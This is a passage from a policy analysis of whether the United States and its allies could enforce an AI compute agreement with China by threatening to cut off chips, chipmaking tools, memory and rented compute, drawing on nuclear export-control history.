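The supplier also needs to estimate the rival's stock of compute, and published estimates for China differ widely. *The AI Weekly* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, cites the research group Epoch AI in giving the United States about 75% of the world's frontier AI compute and China 15%. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that China will own less than 5% as much compute as the United States in 2026. Epoch AI counted more than 15 million H100-equivalents worldwide in January, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Of that total, China would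 have about 2.3 million by MUFG's estimate and, using MUFG's figure for the American share, less than 0.6 million by King's. Losing 0.3 million H100-equivalents would be a modest setback for China if MUFG is right but a severe one if King is.

The estimates disagree partly because they use different definitions. King counts only chips that China owns, but thinks compute rented from US cloud companies could add more than 60%. CSIS expected China to have 4.6 million accelerators at the end of 2025, against 14.3 million in the United States, but this count treats weak and strong chips alike. Counting in H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* does, can also overstate how much compute a stock provides if the chips run far below their peak speed, as LongCat's apparently did.

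### The H200 episode

These figures help estimate how much a cutoff would hurt China, but not how much harm Beijing would accept. The best evidence on this comes from Washington's offer to sell China a chip better than China's own.

In August 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume sales of weaker AI chips to China and asked for 15% of the revenue. In December it agreed to H200 sales for a 25% cut, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department switched from presuming denial of such exports to reviewing them case by case (Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*). Nvidia had to route the chips from Taiwan through the United States so that the government could collect its share as a tariff. By May Washington had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

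Beijing then held up the purchases. Every order needed approval from China's economic planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. In July, Chinese officials told companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total, but should prioritize Chinese chips for running models. ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in the summer. Beijing wanted most of the rest to stay in Hong Kong, which does not have enough electricity to run them.

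By early November, about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report. Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter before it halted shipments. AsiaOne reported that Nvidia gave no reason for the halt. However, Nvidia announced it a day after Washington issued new export rules (Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026)), so Beijing's reluctance to approve imports may not fully explain the halt.

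Soon after the December offer, Burnham (2025) wrote in *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* that China did not want the chips, and he took the deal as proof that China had become America's peer. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China’s AI Military Ambitions*, thinks instead that Beijing's strategy is to build its own industry while its companies use American chips to stay competitive.

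Later evidence supports Bresnick. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that US rules allow, worth over $35 billion at list prices. Chinese companies clearly still wanted foreign chips, but their government was willing to leave them without enough.

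A rival's willingness to give up compute weakens a threat much as independence does. If the rival in the invented example would give up 0.4 million H100-equivalents a year to protect its own industry, F has to exceed 0.9 million, not 0.5 million, before a cutoff deters it. But the H200 episode did not test a complete cutoff, because while Beijing was refusing H200s, Chinese companies could still buy weaker Nvidia chips, rent compute abroad and obtain some smuggled hardware. Beijing could also change its mind about the chips in Hong Kong, and it had a bargaining reason to look indifferent.

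### Putting a date on it

To estimate when its leverage will end, the supplier has to compare how fast the rival's chip output and chip needs are growing. In the example with F at 1.2 million, domestic factories supply 0.8 million of the 2 million chips the rival adds. Suppose that these factories' output grows by 80% a year and that leverage ends when they can supply three quarters of the added chips.

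| Yearly growth in the rival's additions | Leverage ends after | Rival makes all its chips after |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1 years | 1.6 years |
| 40% | 2.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 70% | 11 years | 16 years |

No industry is likely to grow by 80% a year for a decade, so the bottom row means that the leverage has no foreseeable end. The top row is more troubling for a compute agreement. If a cap holds the rival's additions steady, its factories can fill the whole allowance sooner, so a strict cap could shorten the life of the leverage that enforces it.

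China's demand may be growing about as fast as its output. Zhang cites a think tank's estimate that the world market for AI chips grew by more than 80% by value in the year to the first half of 2026. The same estimate puts China's share at 6% of supply and 20% to 30% of demand. On those figures, Chinese manufacturers could meet at most 20% to 30% of China's demand by value, well below their 47% share of chips shipped.

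Forecasters disagree partly because they differ on how much compute China needs. Chan says Chinese policymakers care more about spreading AI through the economy than about building artificial general intelligence. He thinks China's AI industry can probably keep advancing as the country makes more usable chips, and that export controls may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer run. CSIS assumes a race to build the most capable systems. It expects China to find enough chips in the near term but to struggle if a single leading model requires millions of them by 2030. In that case, supply leverage could grow for a time. Bresnick also expects China to need American chips for training, at least in the short term, but doubts that stricter controls would add much to China's drive for self-sufficiency, since Beijing already expects to lose access.

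The evidence supports separate dates for running models and for training them. The threat to withhold finished chips is already weak for running models, where the main problem is quantity. For training the best ones, it probably keeps some force until Huawei can deliver the Ascend 960 in large numbers, so at least until late 2027 and possibly for years after that. Several developments should change this estimate:

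- DeepSeek, or another leading developer that can get Nvidia chips, trains its main model on Chinese ones. This would bring the date forward more than another model from a company committed to Huawei.
- The unofficial price of H200 servers falls while Beijing still blocks large imports. This would suggest that Chinese chips are meeting the demand.
- Huawei cuts its prices or starts exporting in volume, which it says it cannot do now.
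- Beijing releases the H200s in Hong Kong in bulk, a sign that the shortage has become too costly. The date should then move back.
- The largest American training runs grow faster than Chinese output, so that "enough" becomes a higher number. This would also move the date back, provided China is trying to match them.

Launch dates should count for less, because Huawei can release a chip early and still make too few. Import records are more useful, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an open database that combines customs figures with data on domestic production. But imports can fall either because the rival needs fewer foreign chips or because its government has decided to go without them, so the supplier should also check prices and developers' complaints.

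## Finding the foreign inputs a chip-making rival still needs

A rival that makes its own AI chips may still need foreign machines, materials or services. Each of these is a residual dependency. Domestically made chips that rely on one count towards F, the part of the rival's yearly additions that a cutoff would remove. If Chinese factories could not run for a year without Dutch spare parts, F could be large even after China had stopped importing finished chips.

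Four tests help to decide whether a dependency can carry enforcement:

- How soon would a cutoff reduce the rival's chip output or the compute it can use? The effect has to arrive within the response window, while the supplier state can still answer a breach effectively.
- How hard is the input to replace or stockpile?
- How many governments must agree to cut it?
- What can the rival cut in return?

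The supplier must also be providing the input now, because otherwise it cannot threaten to stop. This rules out the input that China finds hardest to make, which is already withheld.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

ASML has never shipped an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine to China. Richard Yu, a Huawei executive, acknowledged in October that China still relies on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which need several passes to print the finest patterns, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Admits China Lacks EUV Hardware* (2026). Huawei is trying to compensate with chip designs that shorten the wiring.

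Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reports that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen have built a prototype EUV machine. The official goal is to make working chips with it by 2028, but people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Inside China's Secret Push to Build Its Own Extreme UV Chip Machine*. The hardest part to copy is the optics, which the German company Zeiss makes for ASML.

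Outside experts expect a longer wait. Analysts at the bank UBS compared patents and concluded that China will not have a viable EUV machine within a decade, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports similar doubts about Langdao Silex, a Shanghai startup that promises to commercialize its EUV light source in three to five years. Ahn Jin-ho, a South Korean EUV specialist, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless.

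The evidence on both sides is weak, because a startup has investors to impress and a secret program may not file patents. An agreement's designers could reasonably plan for the first Chinese EUV chips around 2030 and for large volumes some years later. Until then, the lack of EUV keeps Chinese chips scarce and costly, which prolongs China's need for other foreign inputs. But the supplier has no EUV shipments to China that it could threaten to cut off.

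### Servicing older lithography machines

China depends on ASML for its DUV machines. Chinese factories print their most advanced chips with immersion DUV, in which a film of water between the lens and the wafer sharpens the image. The Dutch government requires export licences for these machines.

China has started to make its own immersion lithography machines. Shanghai Aishengna delivered its first five in July for factories to test, according to *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at five machines a year, against 130 for ASML. UBS expects high-volume production of immersion machines in two to five years. Chinese companies do much better in etching and deposition, the steps that carve patterns into a wafer and add thin films to it. But a Chinese substitute can still depend on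 foreign parts. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the flagship Chinese machine uses Zeiss lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML.

A ban on new machines would only slow the growth of Chinese chip output, while ending the servicing of installed machines could reduce what existing factories make. Servicing covers repairs, software updates and training. ASML advertises that it fills more than 99% of requests for parts within 24 hours. In 2024, when the Dutch government was considering letting ASML's servicing licences lapse, the trade publication Evertiq reported that a lapse could severely disrupt SMIC's most advanced production.

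The speed of the effect is uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a foundry has 100 machines and that 4% of those still working fail each month without service. About 78 would work after six months and 61 after a year. The foundry could slow the decline by stripping broken machines for parts, and it could give AI chips priority. If AI chips needed only 30 machines, and any of the 100 would do, the foundry could protect its AI output for almost two and a half years while making fewer chips for phones and cars. Losing those chips might still deter the rival's government, but it would not limit AI compute in the meantime.

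Washington can't end the servicing on its own without a dispute with allies. The MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in April, would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match US limits on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment. The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*, 2026). The bill puts up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

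### High-bandwidth memory

The South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung took 50% and 33% of worldwide high-bandwidth memory revenue in the second quarter, and the American company Micron took 18%.

In late October, China's CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory, within two months. Only 20% to 30% of its chips were usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) attributes these figures to people familiar with the matter. If both companies' wafers hold the same number of chips, CXMT needs 2.3 to 3.5 times as many wafers for the same usable output. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

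The United States tightened its controls on this memory in December 2024, which ended most of the legal trade that a supplier could threaten to stop. Chinese chipmakers have since turned to unofficial channels, where the memory can cost several times more, so further pressure would have to come from catching smugglers. A supplier could regain leverage by licensing sales while the rival complied. If it then stopped them, the rival could not finish its processors once its stocks of memory ran out. Finished memory keeps for years, so the supplier would have to deliver it in small batches to prevent stockpiling.

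Beijing might also refuse the offer in order to protect CXMT, as it protected Huawei from the H200. CXMT can afford to persist with poor yields for a while. Its third-quarter revenue was 118.7 billion yuan, about seven times the figure a year earlier, according to Zhang.

### Design software and photoresists

Engineers use chip design software to arrange billions of transistors and to check the design before a factory makes the chip. Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, the US-based arm of a German company, sell most of it. Chinese suppliers such as Empyrean cover many of the steps, but as of 2025 they did not offer a full replacement for designing the most advanced chips. A cutoff would not affect chips already in production. Designers could keep using installed copies for a time, legally or not, but they would not get the updates they need for new manufacturing processes.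 The cutoff would therefore hurt only the next generation of chips, perhaps one to three years later, which is too slow to work as a response to a breach of the limits.

Photoresists are light-sensitive liquids that coat a wafer so that a lithography machine can print on it. A few Japanese companies, including JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu, make most of the advanced ones. Chinese companies make simpler kinds, but as of 2025 they had a small share of the market for immersion lithography photoresists. Many photoresists last less than a year, so a factory cannot store enough for a long cutoff. The factory also has to test any substitute for months, because small differences can ruin the pattern. Chip output would probably start to fall within a year of a cutoff, after the factory had used up its stock and spent around three months finishing the wafers already in process. Japanese companies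 are also strong in silicon wafers and in the blank plates for the masks that carry chip patterns. These keep longer, so a cutoff would take longer to have an effect.

### Compute rented in foreign data centers

The US rule on overseas data centers that rent compute to Chinese companies took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export control agency, says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around chip controls through remote access. EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) notes that BIS did not estimate how much computing power Chinese companies rent.

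The rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data center if the sender knows that the center will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), where

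TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of roughly 15,800. The threshold therefore equals only about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would need just over a year to perform the 10^25 FLOP that Meituan used to train LongCat-2.0. Linked data centers count together toward the threshold. A Chinese company could rent smaller amounts of compute in several unconnected ones, but this would suit running models better than training them.

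Cutting off rented compute would take effect sooner than any other measure, because an operator can close an account in a day and nobody can stockpile computing time. But the rule gives data centers that already served Chinese companies 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". That penalty works only on operators that want more American chips.

If King is right that renting from US cloud companies could add more than 60% to the compute China owns, rented compute would make up over a third of China's total. Some of it may be inside the United States, where export rules would not cover it. China can also move some of the work home, though training would be harder to move. The AI developer Zhipu said it ran its GLM-5.3-Flash model entirely on 100,000 Chinese chips during a trial (Chen, 2026, *Chinese chipmakers, AI model companies urged to join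 hands*).

The United States has more control over rented compute than over Dutch machines, because its rules apply to American chips wherever they are, but it still needs help from the countries that host the data centers. The same rule now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US-owned buyers. Officials there may not be eager to help enforce a rule that costs them investment.

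### The four tests side by side

The times in the table are rough judgments, especially for software and photoresists.

| Input | Time until a cutoff reduces AI chips or compute | Replacing or stockpiling it | Governments that must agree | What China could do in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | No effect, as China has none | First chips around 2030, large volumes later | Netherlands, US | Little, since nothing would change |
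| Servicing of DUV machines | Months, or over two years if China protects AI chips | Volume production of new machines in two to five years; some spare parts keep | Netherlands, Japan, US | Withhold rare earths; buy less from ASML |
| High-bandwidth memory | Months, once stocks run out; much legal trade has already ended | CXMT is starting with poor yields; finished memory keeps for years | South Korea, US | Withhold rare earths; press Korean companies with factories in China |
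| Design software | One to three years | Installed copies keep working for a time | US, perhaps Germany | Withhold rare earths; hold up company mergers |
| Photoresists | Up to a year | Hard to replace quickly; most spoil within a year | Japan | Withhold rare earths |
| Rented compute | Days, or 90 days under the US rule | Nobody can stockpile it; Chinese chips can replace part of it | US, with help from host countries | Withhold rare earths; take its contracts elsewhere |

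Rented compute and DUV servicing look most useful, and they complement each other. Closing rented-compute accounts abroad is a quick penalty but doesn't affect China's own factories, while ending DUV servicing is slower but affects the chips China makes for itself. Withholding photoresists could have a similar effect to ending servicing, and might work faster, but the decision would rest mainly with Japan.

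### Rare earths as counter-leverage

Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which are used in the strong magnets in cars, missiles and factory machines. China refines about 90% of the world's supply. The export controls it imposed on them in 2025, in response to US tariffs, reduced shipments to the United States and other countries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

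China's rare-earth controls do well as a threat on the same four tests. Some car factories stopped for lack of magnets within about two months. Mines and refineries elsewhere take years to build, and Beijing can act without asking an ally. The United States can retaliate, but it has already backed down twice on chip technology. In May 2025 it required the main sellers of chip design software to get licences for sales to China, then dropped the requirement in July as part of a trade deal that also covered rare earths. That autumn Beijing announced much broader rare-earth controls. Washington then suspended for a year its rule extending export restrictions to subsidiaries of companies already on its restricted list, and Beijing suspended the new controls.

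The suspension has not fully restored supply. In September 2026 the White House said it was still working with China to return shipments to "appropriate levels". The two presidents extended their trade truce by only two months, so Beijing may soon be free to tighten controls again.

The threat of retaliation does not always stop Washington. On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted alone on remote access to chips, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). The US rule took effect two days later. But restricting a few data centers is a much smaller step than ending service for China's chip factories, and Beijing would probably retaliate more harshly if Washington ended that service.

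Counter-leverage weakens a cutoff threat by making the rival doubt that the supplier will carry it out. If the supplier's fear of losing rare earths reduces the probability of a cutoff to one in four, F in the earlier invented example has to exceed 2 million H100-equivalents. That is everything the agreement allows the rival to add in a year, so no partial dependency would be enough.

The probability falls further when several governments must agree. If there are three and each has an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all three will agree only about half the time. China can also direct its retaliation at the most exposed country. A supplier state may do more to make a compute agreement credible by stockpiling magnets and paying for refineries outside China than by finding another item to restrict.

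### Whether using a dependency destroys it

The main objection to threatening to cut off the foreign inputs a rival still needs is that the threat speeds up their replacement. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in October that the MATCH Act would accelerate China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an obvious interest in this argument, since it expects about 20% of its sales this year to come from China. But independent evidence also supports it. CXMT is going into production with yields that would make little commercial sense if Chinese chipmakers could buy enough foreign memory, and Huawei is paying for the development of Chinese lithography machines.

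A rival that wants to replace a foreign input may not be able to do so quickly. China has never been able to buy an EUV machine, which gave it strong reason to build one, but it still has only a prototype. Some inputs may take so long to replace that the rival would still need them in the early years of an agreement, while the two sides establish other reasons to comply.

A rough calculation shows how long China might need foreign servicing for its DUV machines. Suppose Chinese factories use 200 foreign immersion machines, and Chinese companies make five adequate replacements in the first year and double their output every year. They would have made 155 after five years and pass 200 during the sixth. But if AI chips needed only 40 machines, China could replace those during the fourth year. The supplier should plan on the shorter period, because a government facing a cutoff would put AI chips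 first.

The reply has limits. EUV is the strongest example of an input that is slow to replace, but withholding it can't serve as a threat, and the inputs that can are likely to stop working as threats sooner. Replacement may also take less time than ASML's history suggests if AI speeds up engineering. IFP, a Washington think tank, cites an estimate by the research organization METR that AI will be able to do over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. Designing lithography machines is different work, but it too may go faster than it did in the 2000s.

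IFP recommends stricter controls on chipmaking equipment to extend the American lead and give the United States more leverage. These aims can conflict, because ending sales and servicing now would slow China's chip industry but leave less to cut off later if China broke an agreement. A supplier that wants a compute cap may do better to keep servicing existing machines while the rival complies, even if it restricts sales of new ones.

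Continued servicing would also weaken the commercial case for Chinese substitutes. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects new factories in China to support demand for chipmaking equipment in 2027 and beyond, so Chinese chipmakers evidently still want foreign machines when they can get them. But Beijing would still have a political motive to develop substitutes, because Bresnick thinks it already expects to lose access. A promise to keep servicing would therefore give the supplier some time, but probably not change China's plans.

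## What happened to earlier supplier controls once their targets could build

Several governments have withheld a technology from a country that later learned to make it. Nuclear weapons provide the longest record, because suppliers have tried since the 1950s to limit who can make bomb material. The processors in Chinese supercomputers provide a shorter record that is closer to AI.

### Uranium centrifuges

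Only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction in a bomb. Gas centrifuges enrich uranium, meaning they raise that share, by spinning uranium gas so fast that the heavier form collects near the wall. Each machine separates very little, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them into cascades. A plant that makes fuel for power stations can also make bomb material with little modification, so suppliers restrict centrifuges and their parts.

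R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, studied centrifuge development in 20 countries in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He concluded that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or materials that export controls can block. He had interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*.

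Kemp reported in a chapter of Sokolski's *Moving Beyond Pretense* that 17 of the 20 countries started with small, simple centrifuges that export controls do not effectively cover. Fourteen developed them without foreign help to a level suitable for making weapons. Where Kemp knew the dates, countries working alone took an average of 25 months, give or take 11, to reach a design ready for mass production. The early American and British teams never had more than 15 technical staff and took about 15 months. Australia's team never had more than six people and needed almost six years to get a cascade working.

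Mass production was also feasible. About 5,000 simple centrifuges can make 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. A workshop making 20 a day would need 250 working days to build them. The machines would cost $9 million at a German company's asking price from around 1960, about $1,800 each in 2012 money, not counting the building, pipes and control systems. Britain hired unskilled workers to make the parts for its pilot plant on an assembly line. Its engineers drove their first centrifuges with hi-fi amplifiers, a substitute for electrical equipment that suppliers now control.

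The United States tried to use secrecy to stop the spread of centrifuge technology. In 1960 it persuaded every Western research program to classify its work, but it had already published reports by Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had helped develop the Soviet centrifuge as a prisoner of war. Nine countries had successful programs within a decade. The United States also gave its customers a reason to become self-sufficient. In 1973 it briefly stopped taking orders for enriched uranium because it feared it could not meet demand, and customers learned that supply could stop even if they had done nothing wrong.

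Peter Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, largely agreed with Kemp, but put the number of countries that had succeeded alone at 13. Jenkins was formerly Britain's ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. He attributed the small number of nuclear-armed states to the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, under which most countries promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. He counted only nine members known or suspected to have pursued secret nuclear work, and wrote that all but Iraq and Syria had given it up well short of a weapon. This seems to leave out North Korea, which joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

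A more serious objection is that Kemp's sample includes only countries that acquired centrifuges. It would contain the same 20 successes whether 20 countries had tried or 60, so it cannot show how many gave up, or never started, because of controls. Kemp accepts that controls still hinder the spread of high-performance centrifuges and can compound the problems of a badly organized program. Libya's program never succeeded, with or without foreign help. Studies for the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that non-industrial countries such as Cuba or Egypt would need about eight years and outside assistance, according to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*. Most of Kemp's countries did better than that, but many of them were industrial.

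AI chips are harder to build than centrifuges, and nobody can make an advanced one with a machine shop and 15 engineers. Kemp also argued that "the technologies needed to make nuclear weapons have remained static" (quoted in Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014) while countries' own abilities have grown. A centrifuge that was good enough for a bomb in 1960 is still good enough today, but the standard for an adequate AI chip keeps rising.

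Kemp found that foreign purchases helped expose the nuclear programs of Libya and South Africa, while countries that relied on their own industry could stay hidden for decades. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it about 34 years later. A chip factory is much easier to find than a centrifuge plant, but a supplier that stops selling to a rival still loses the information those sales provided.

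Most countries that could enrich uranium never built a bomb. Kemp told MIT News that they probably valued their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States more than a weapon. Taiwan and South Korea abandoned their weapons programs under American pressure, but both relied on the United States for protection. That reliance gave the United States leverage that did not depend on nuclear technology, and it has no comparable leverage over China.

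### India and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. Its plutonium came from a reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules and apply them through their own laws. The test may have mattered less to the group's origin than most accounts suggest. Myron Kratzer, a State Department official at the time, told Kemp in 2011 that Brazil's program was the main reason for forming the group, and that India's test mainly helped conclude a discussion already under way.

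During the 1990s the group made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply (Carnegie Endowment, 2013). Safeguards are the inspections and bookkeeping that show whether nuclear material has gone into weapons. Full-scope safeguards cover all the nuclear material in a country, including what it produces itself. India could not accept them without opening its weapons program to inspectors.

Suppliers' refusal to sell to India slowed its civilian nuclear industry, but India built its own reactors and plutonium plants and tested weapons again in 1998. It still needed foreign uranium because its own mines did not produce enough, and by 2008 many of its power reactors were running well below capacity for lack of fuel. The suppliers could therefore offer India something valuable long after they could no longer stop it from making a bomb.

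In July 2005 President George W. Bush promised Prime Minister Manmohan Singh that he would seek changes to American law and international rules to allow full civilian nuclear trade with India, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted an exemption for India by consensus on 6 September 2008, according to its *NSG Public Statement* (2008). Argentina and Brazil were among the members that agreed.

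The waiver allowed members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group to sell controlled nuclear goods to India for civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards. India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, follow the group's export guidelines, continue its moratorium on nuclear tests and support talks on a treaty to end the production of bomb material. Under its separation plan, India put 14 of its 22 power reactors under safeguards and kept the other eight outside.

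The suppliers gained access to a large market, inspections at the 14 reactors and an Indian promise not to spread the technology, but little that restrained India's own arsenal. India had already observed its test moratorium for ten years. The waiver did not directly mention future tests, according to Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008), although the phrase "without prejudice to national positions" left each supplier free to stop selling if India tested again. India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee (2008), called it a "clean waiver". The commercial gain also came slowly, because an Indian law on liability for nuclear accidents deterred American reactor companies for years.

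In return, the suppliers gave up the principle that only countries with full-scope safeguards could buy from them. The Carnegie Endowment describes this as breaking the link between their rules and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India had never signed the treaty, yet it received trade that other countries could get only by renouncing nuclear weapons.

Partial safeguards also let a country use imports to free its own supply for weapons. Suppose a country mines 400 tonnes of uranium a year and its power reactors use 350, leaving 50 for weapons. If it imports all its reactor fuel, it can use all 400 tonnes for weapons, even if inspectors account for every imported gram. Similarly, a rival that received 300,000 foreign chips for inspected data centers could move 300,000 of its own to uninspected sites. To prevent this, the supplier would have to count the rival's domestic chips too, or cap the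 total.

### Argentina and Brazil

In 1954 Brazil asked to buy enrichment centrifuges from a West German company, but the American occupation authorities refused, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. Brazil received some a few years later, but they were poorly designed, and it started its own centrifuge program in 1979. Argentina built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu that used gaseous diffusion, an older method. Both countries had military governments when these programs began, and neither had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

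The two countries moved toward inspections gradually. They signed an agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation in 1980 and issued joint declarations from 1985 on. Each government then showed the other its most sensitive plant before any treaty required it to. A Brazilian delegation visited Pilcaniyeu in 1987, and an Argentine delegation visited Brazil's centrifuge plant at Aramar in 1988, according to a chronology by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security.

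In July 1991, Argentina and Brazil created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). It keeps a common set of accounts for all nuclear material in both countries and sends each country's inspectors to the other's sites. A separate agreement that December brought in the IAEA. ABACC's inspectors now cover 77 facilities, including five commercial power plants, according to Physics Today's *ABACC to the future*.

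The terms addressed each country's main objections. Under the regional treaty that bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, other members could demand special inspections, which Argentina and Brazil feared would cause conflicts. *The Denuclearization of Brazil and Argentina* (2018) explains that an amendment gave that power to the IAEA alone. The two countries gave up nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as excavation, but kept the right to use nuclear propulsion, which Brazil wanted for submarines.

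Argentina and Brazil each mainly wanted to know that the other was not building a bomb, and inspections let them check directly. Carlos Feu Alvim argues that inspectors have a natural motive to be thorough when checking a neighboring country. Specialists from both countries had also been meeting for years. They designed the verification methods themselves, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and may have helped turn rivalry into cooperation. New civilian governments, in Argentina from 1983 and in Brazil from 1985, had their own reasons to bring military nuclear projects under control.

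The stakes were also low for Brazil and Argentina. The Carnegie Endowment's *Brazil, Argentina, and the Politics of Global Nonproliferation and Nuclear Safeguards* (2016) points out that competition between the two countries never became an arms race. In Powell's bargaining model, neither country's outside option was worth much, and neither expected to pull far ahead. The United States and China each expect to gain a great deal from leading in AI, so reciprocal inspections alone are less likely to satisfy them.

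Argentina and Brazil were also subject to outside influence. No supplier enforced their agreement with a threat, but foreign export controls still applied to both countries, and accepting inspections improved their access to technology. Alvim credits the agreements with a tenfold increase in economic cooperation. Much of that increase probably came from Mercosur, the regional trade bloc that the two countries founded with Paraguay and Uruguay in the same year as ABACC.

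### Chinese supercomputers after 2015

Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, was the world's fastest supercomputer from 2013 to 2015. It used Intel Xeon main processors and Intel Xeon Phi accelerators. Its operators planned to use Intel chips again to double its peak speed in 2015 to 110 petaflops (1.1 × 10^17 FLOP per second), according to TOP500's *Uncle Sam Shocks Intel With a Ban on Xeon Supercomputers in China*.

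In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel it needed a licence to ship chips for these projects. Intel applied and the department refused, as the company confirmed to The Register (2015). In February 2015 the department put four centers associated with Tianhe-2 on its restricted list, citing the machine's use in "nuclear explosive activities". China responded by restricting exports of its own supercomputing hardware, according to Sovereign Data (2015).

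In June 2016, Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer with Chinese processors, took first place in the TOP500 ranking. It reached 93 petaflops on the ranking's test, almost three times Tianhe-2's result. Many people took this as proof that the refusal had backfired.

China was probably going to build TaihuLight even if the US had not refused to license Intel's chip sales. TaihuLight appeared 14 months after the refusal became public and 22 months after Intel first learned that it needed a licence. Designing a new processor and building a machine around it usually takes longer. Fox Business' *The U.S. Government Crushes Intel Corporation's Chinese Supercomputer Chip Sales* noted at the time that several Chinese supercomputers, including Sunway BlueLight, already ran on domestic chips. BlueLight dates from 2011 and used an earlier processor from the same family as TaihuLight's. The refusal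 may have brought the project more money or urgency, but it can't have influenced much of the processor's design.

Tianhe-2 is a better measure of the refusal's effect. Its operators replaced the Xeon Phi accelerators with a Chinese design and kept their existing Intel main processors. The upgraded machine entered the ranking in June 2018 with a peak of about 100 petaflops. The refusal appears to have delayed the upgrade by two to three years, and it led China to develop its own accelerator when it might otherwise have bought one.

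TaihuLight's first place also made Chinese chips look like a better replacement for Intel's than they were. On another standard test, which depends more on memory, it was slower than the original Tianhe-2. It needed only 40,960 processors, a small fraction of the AI accelerators that Huawei now ships in half a year, so building it did not show that China could make enough chips to supply an industry.

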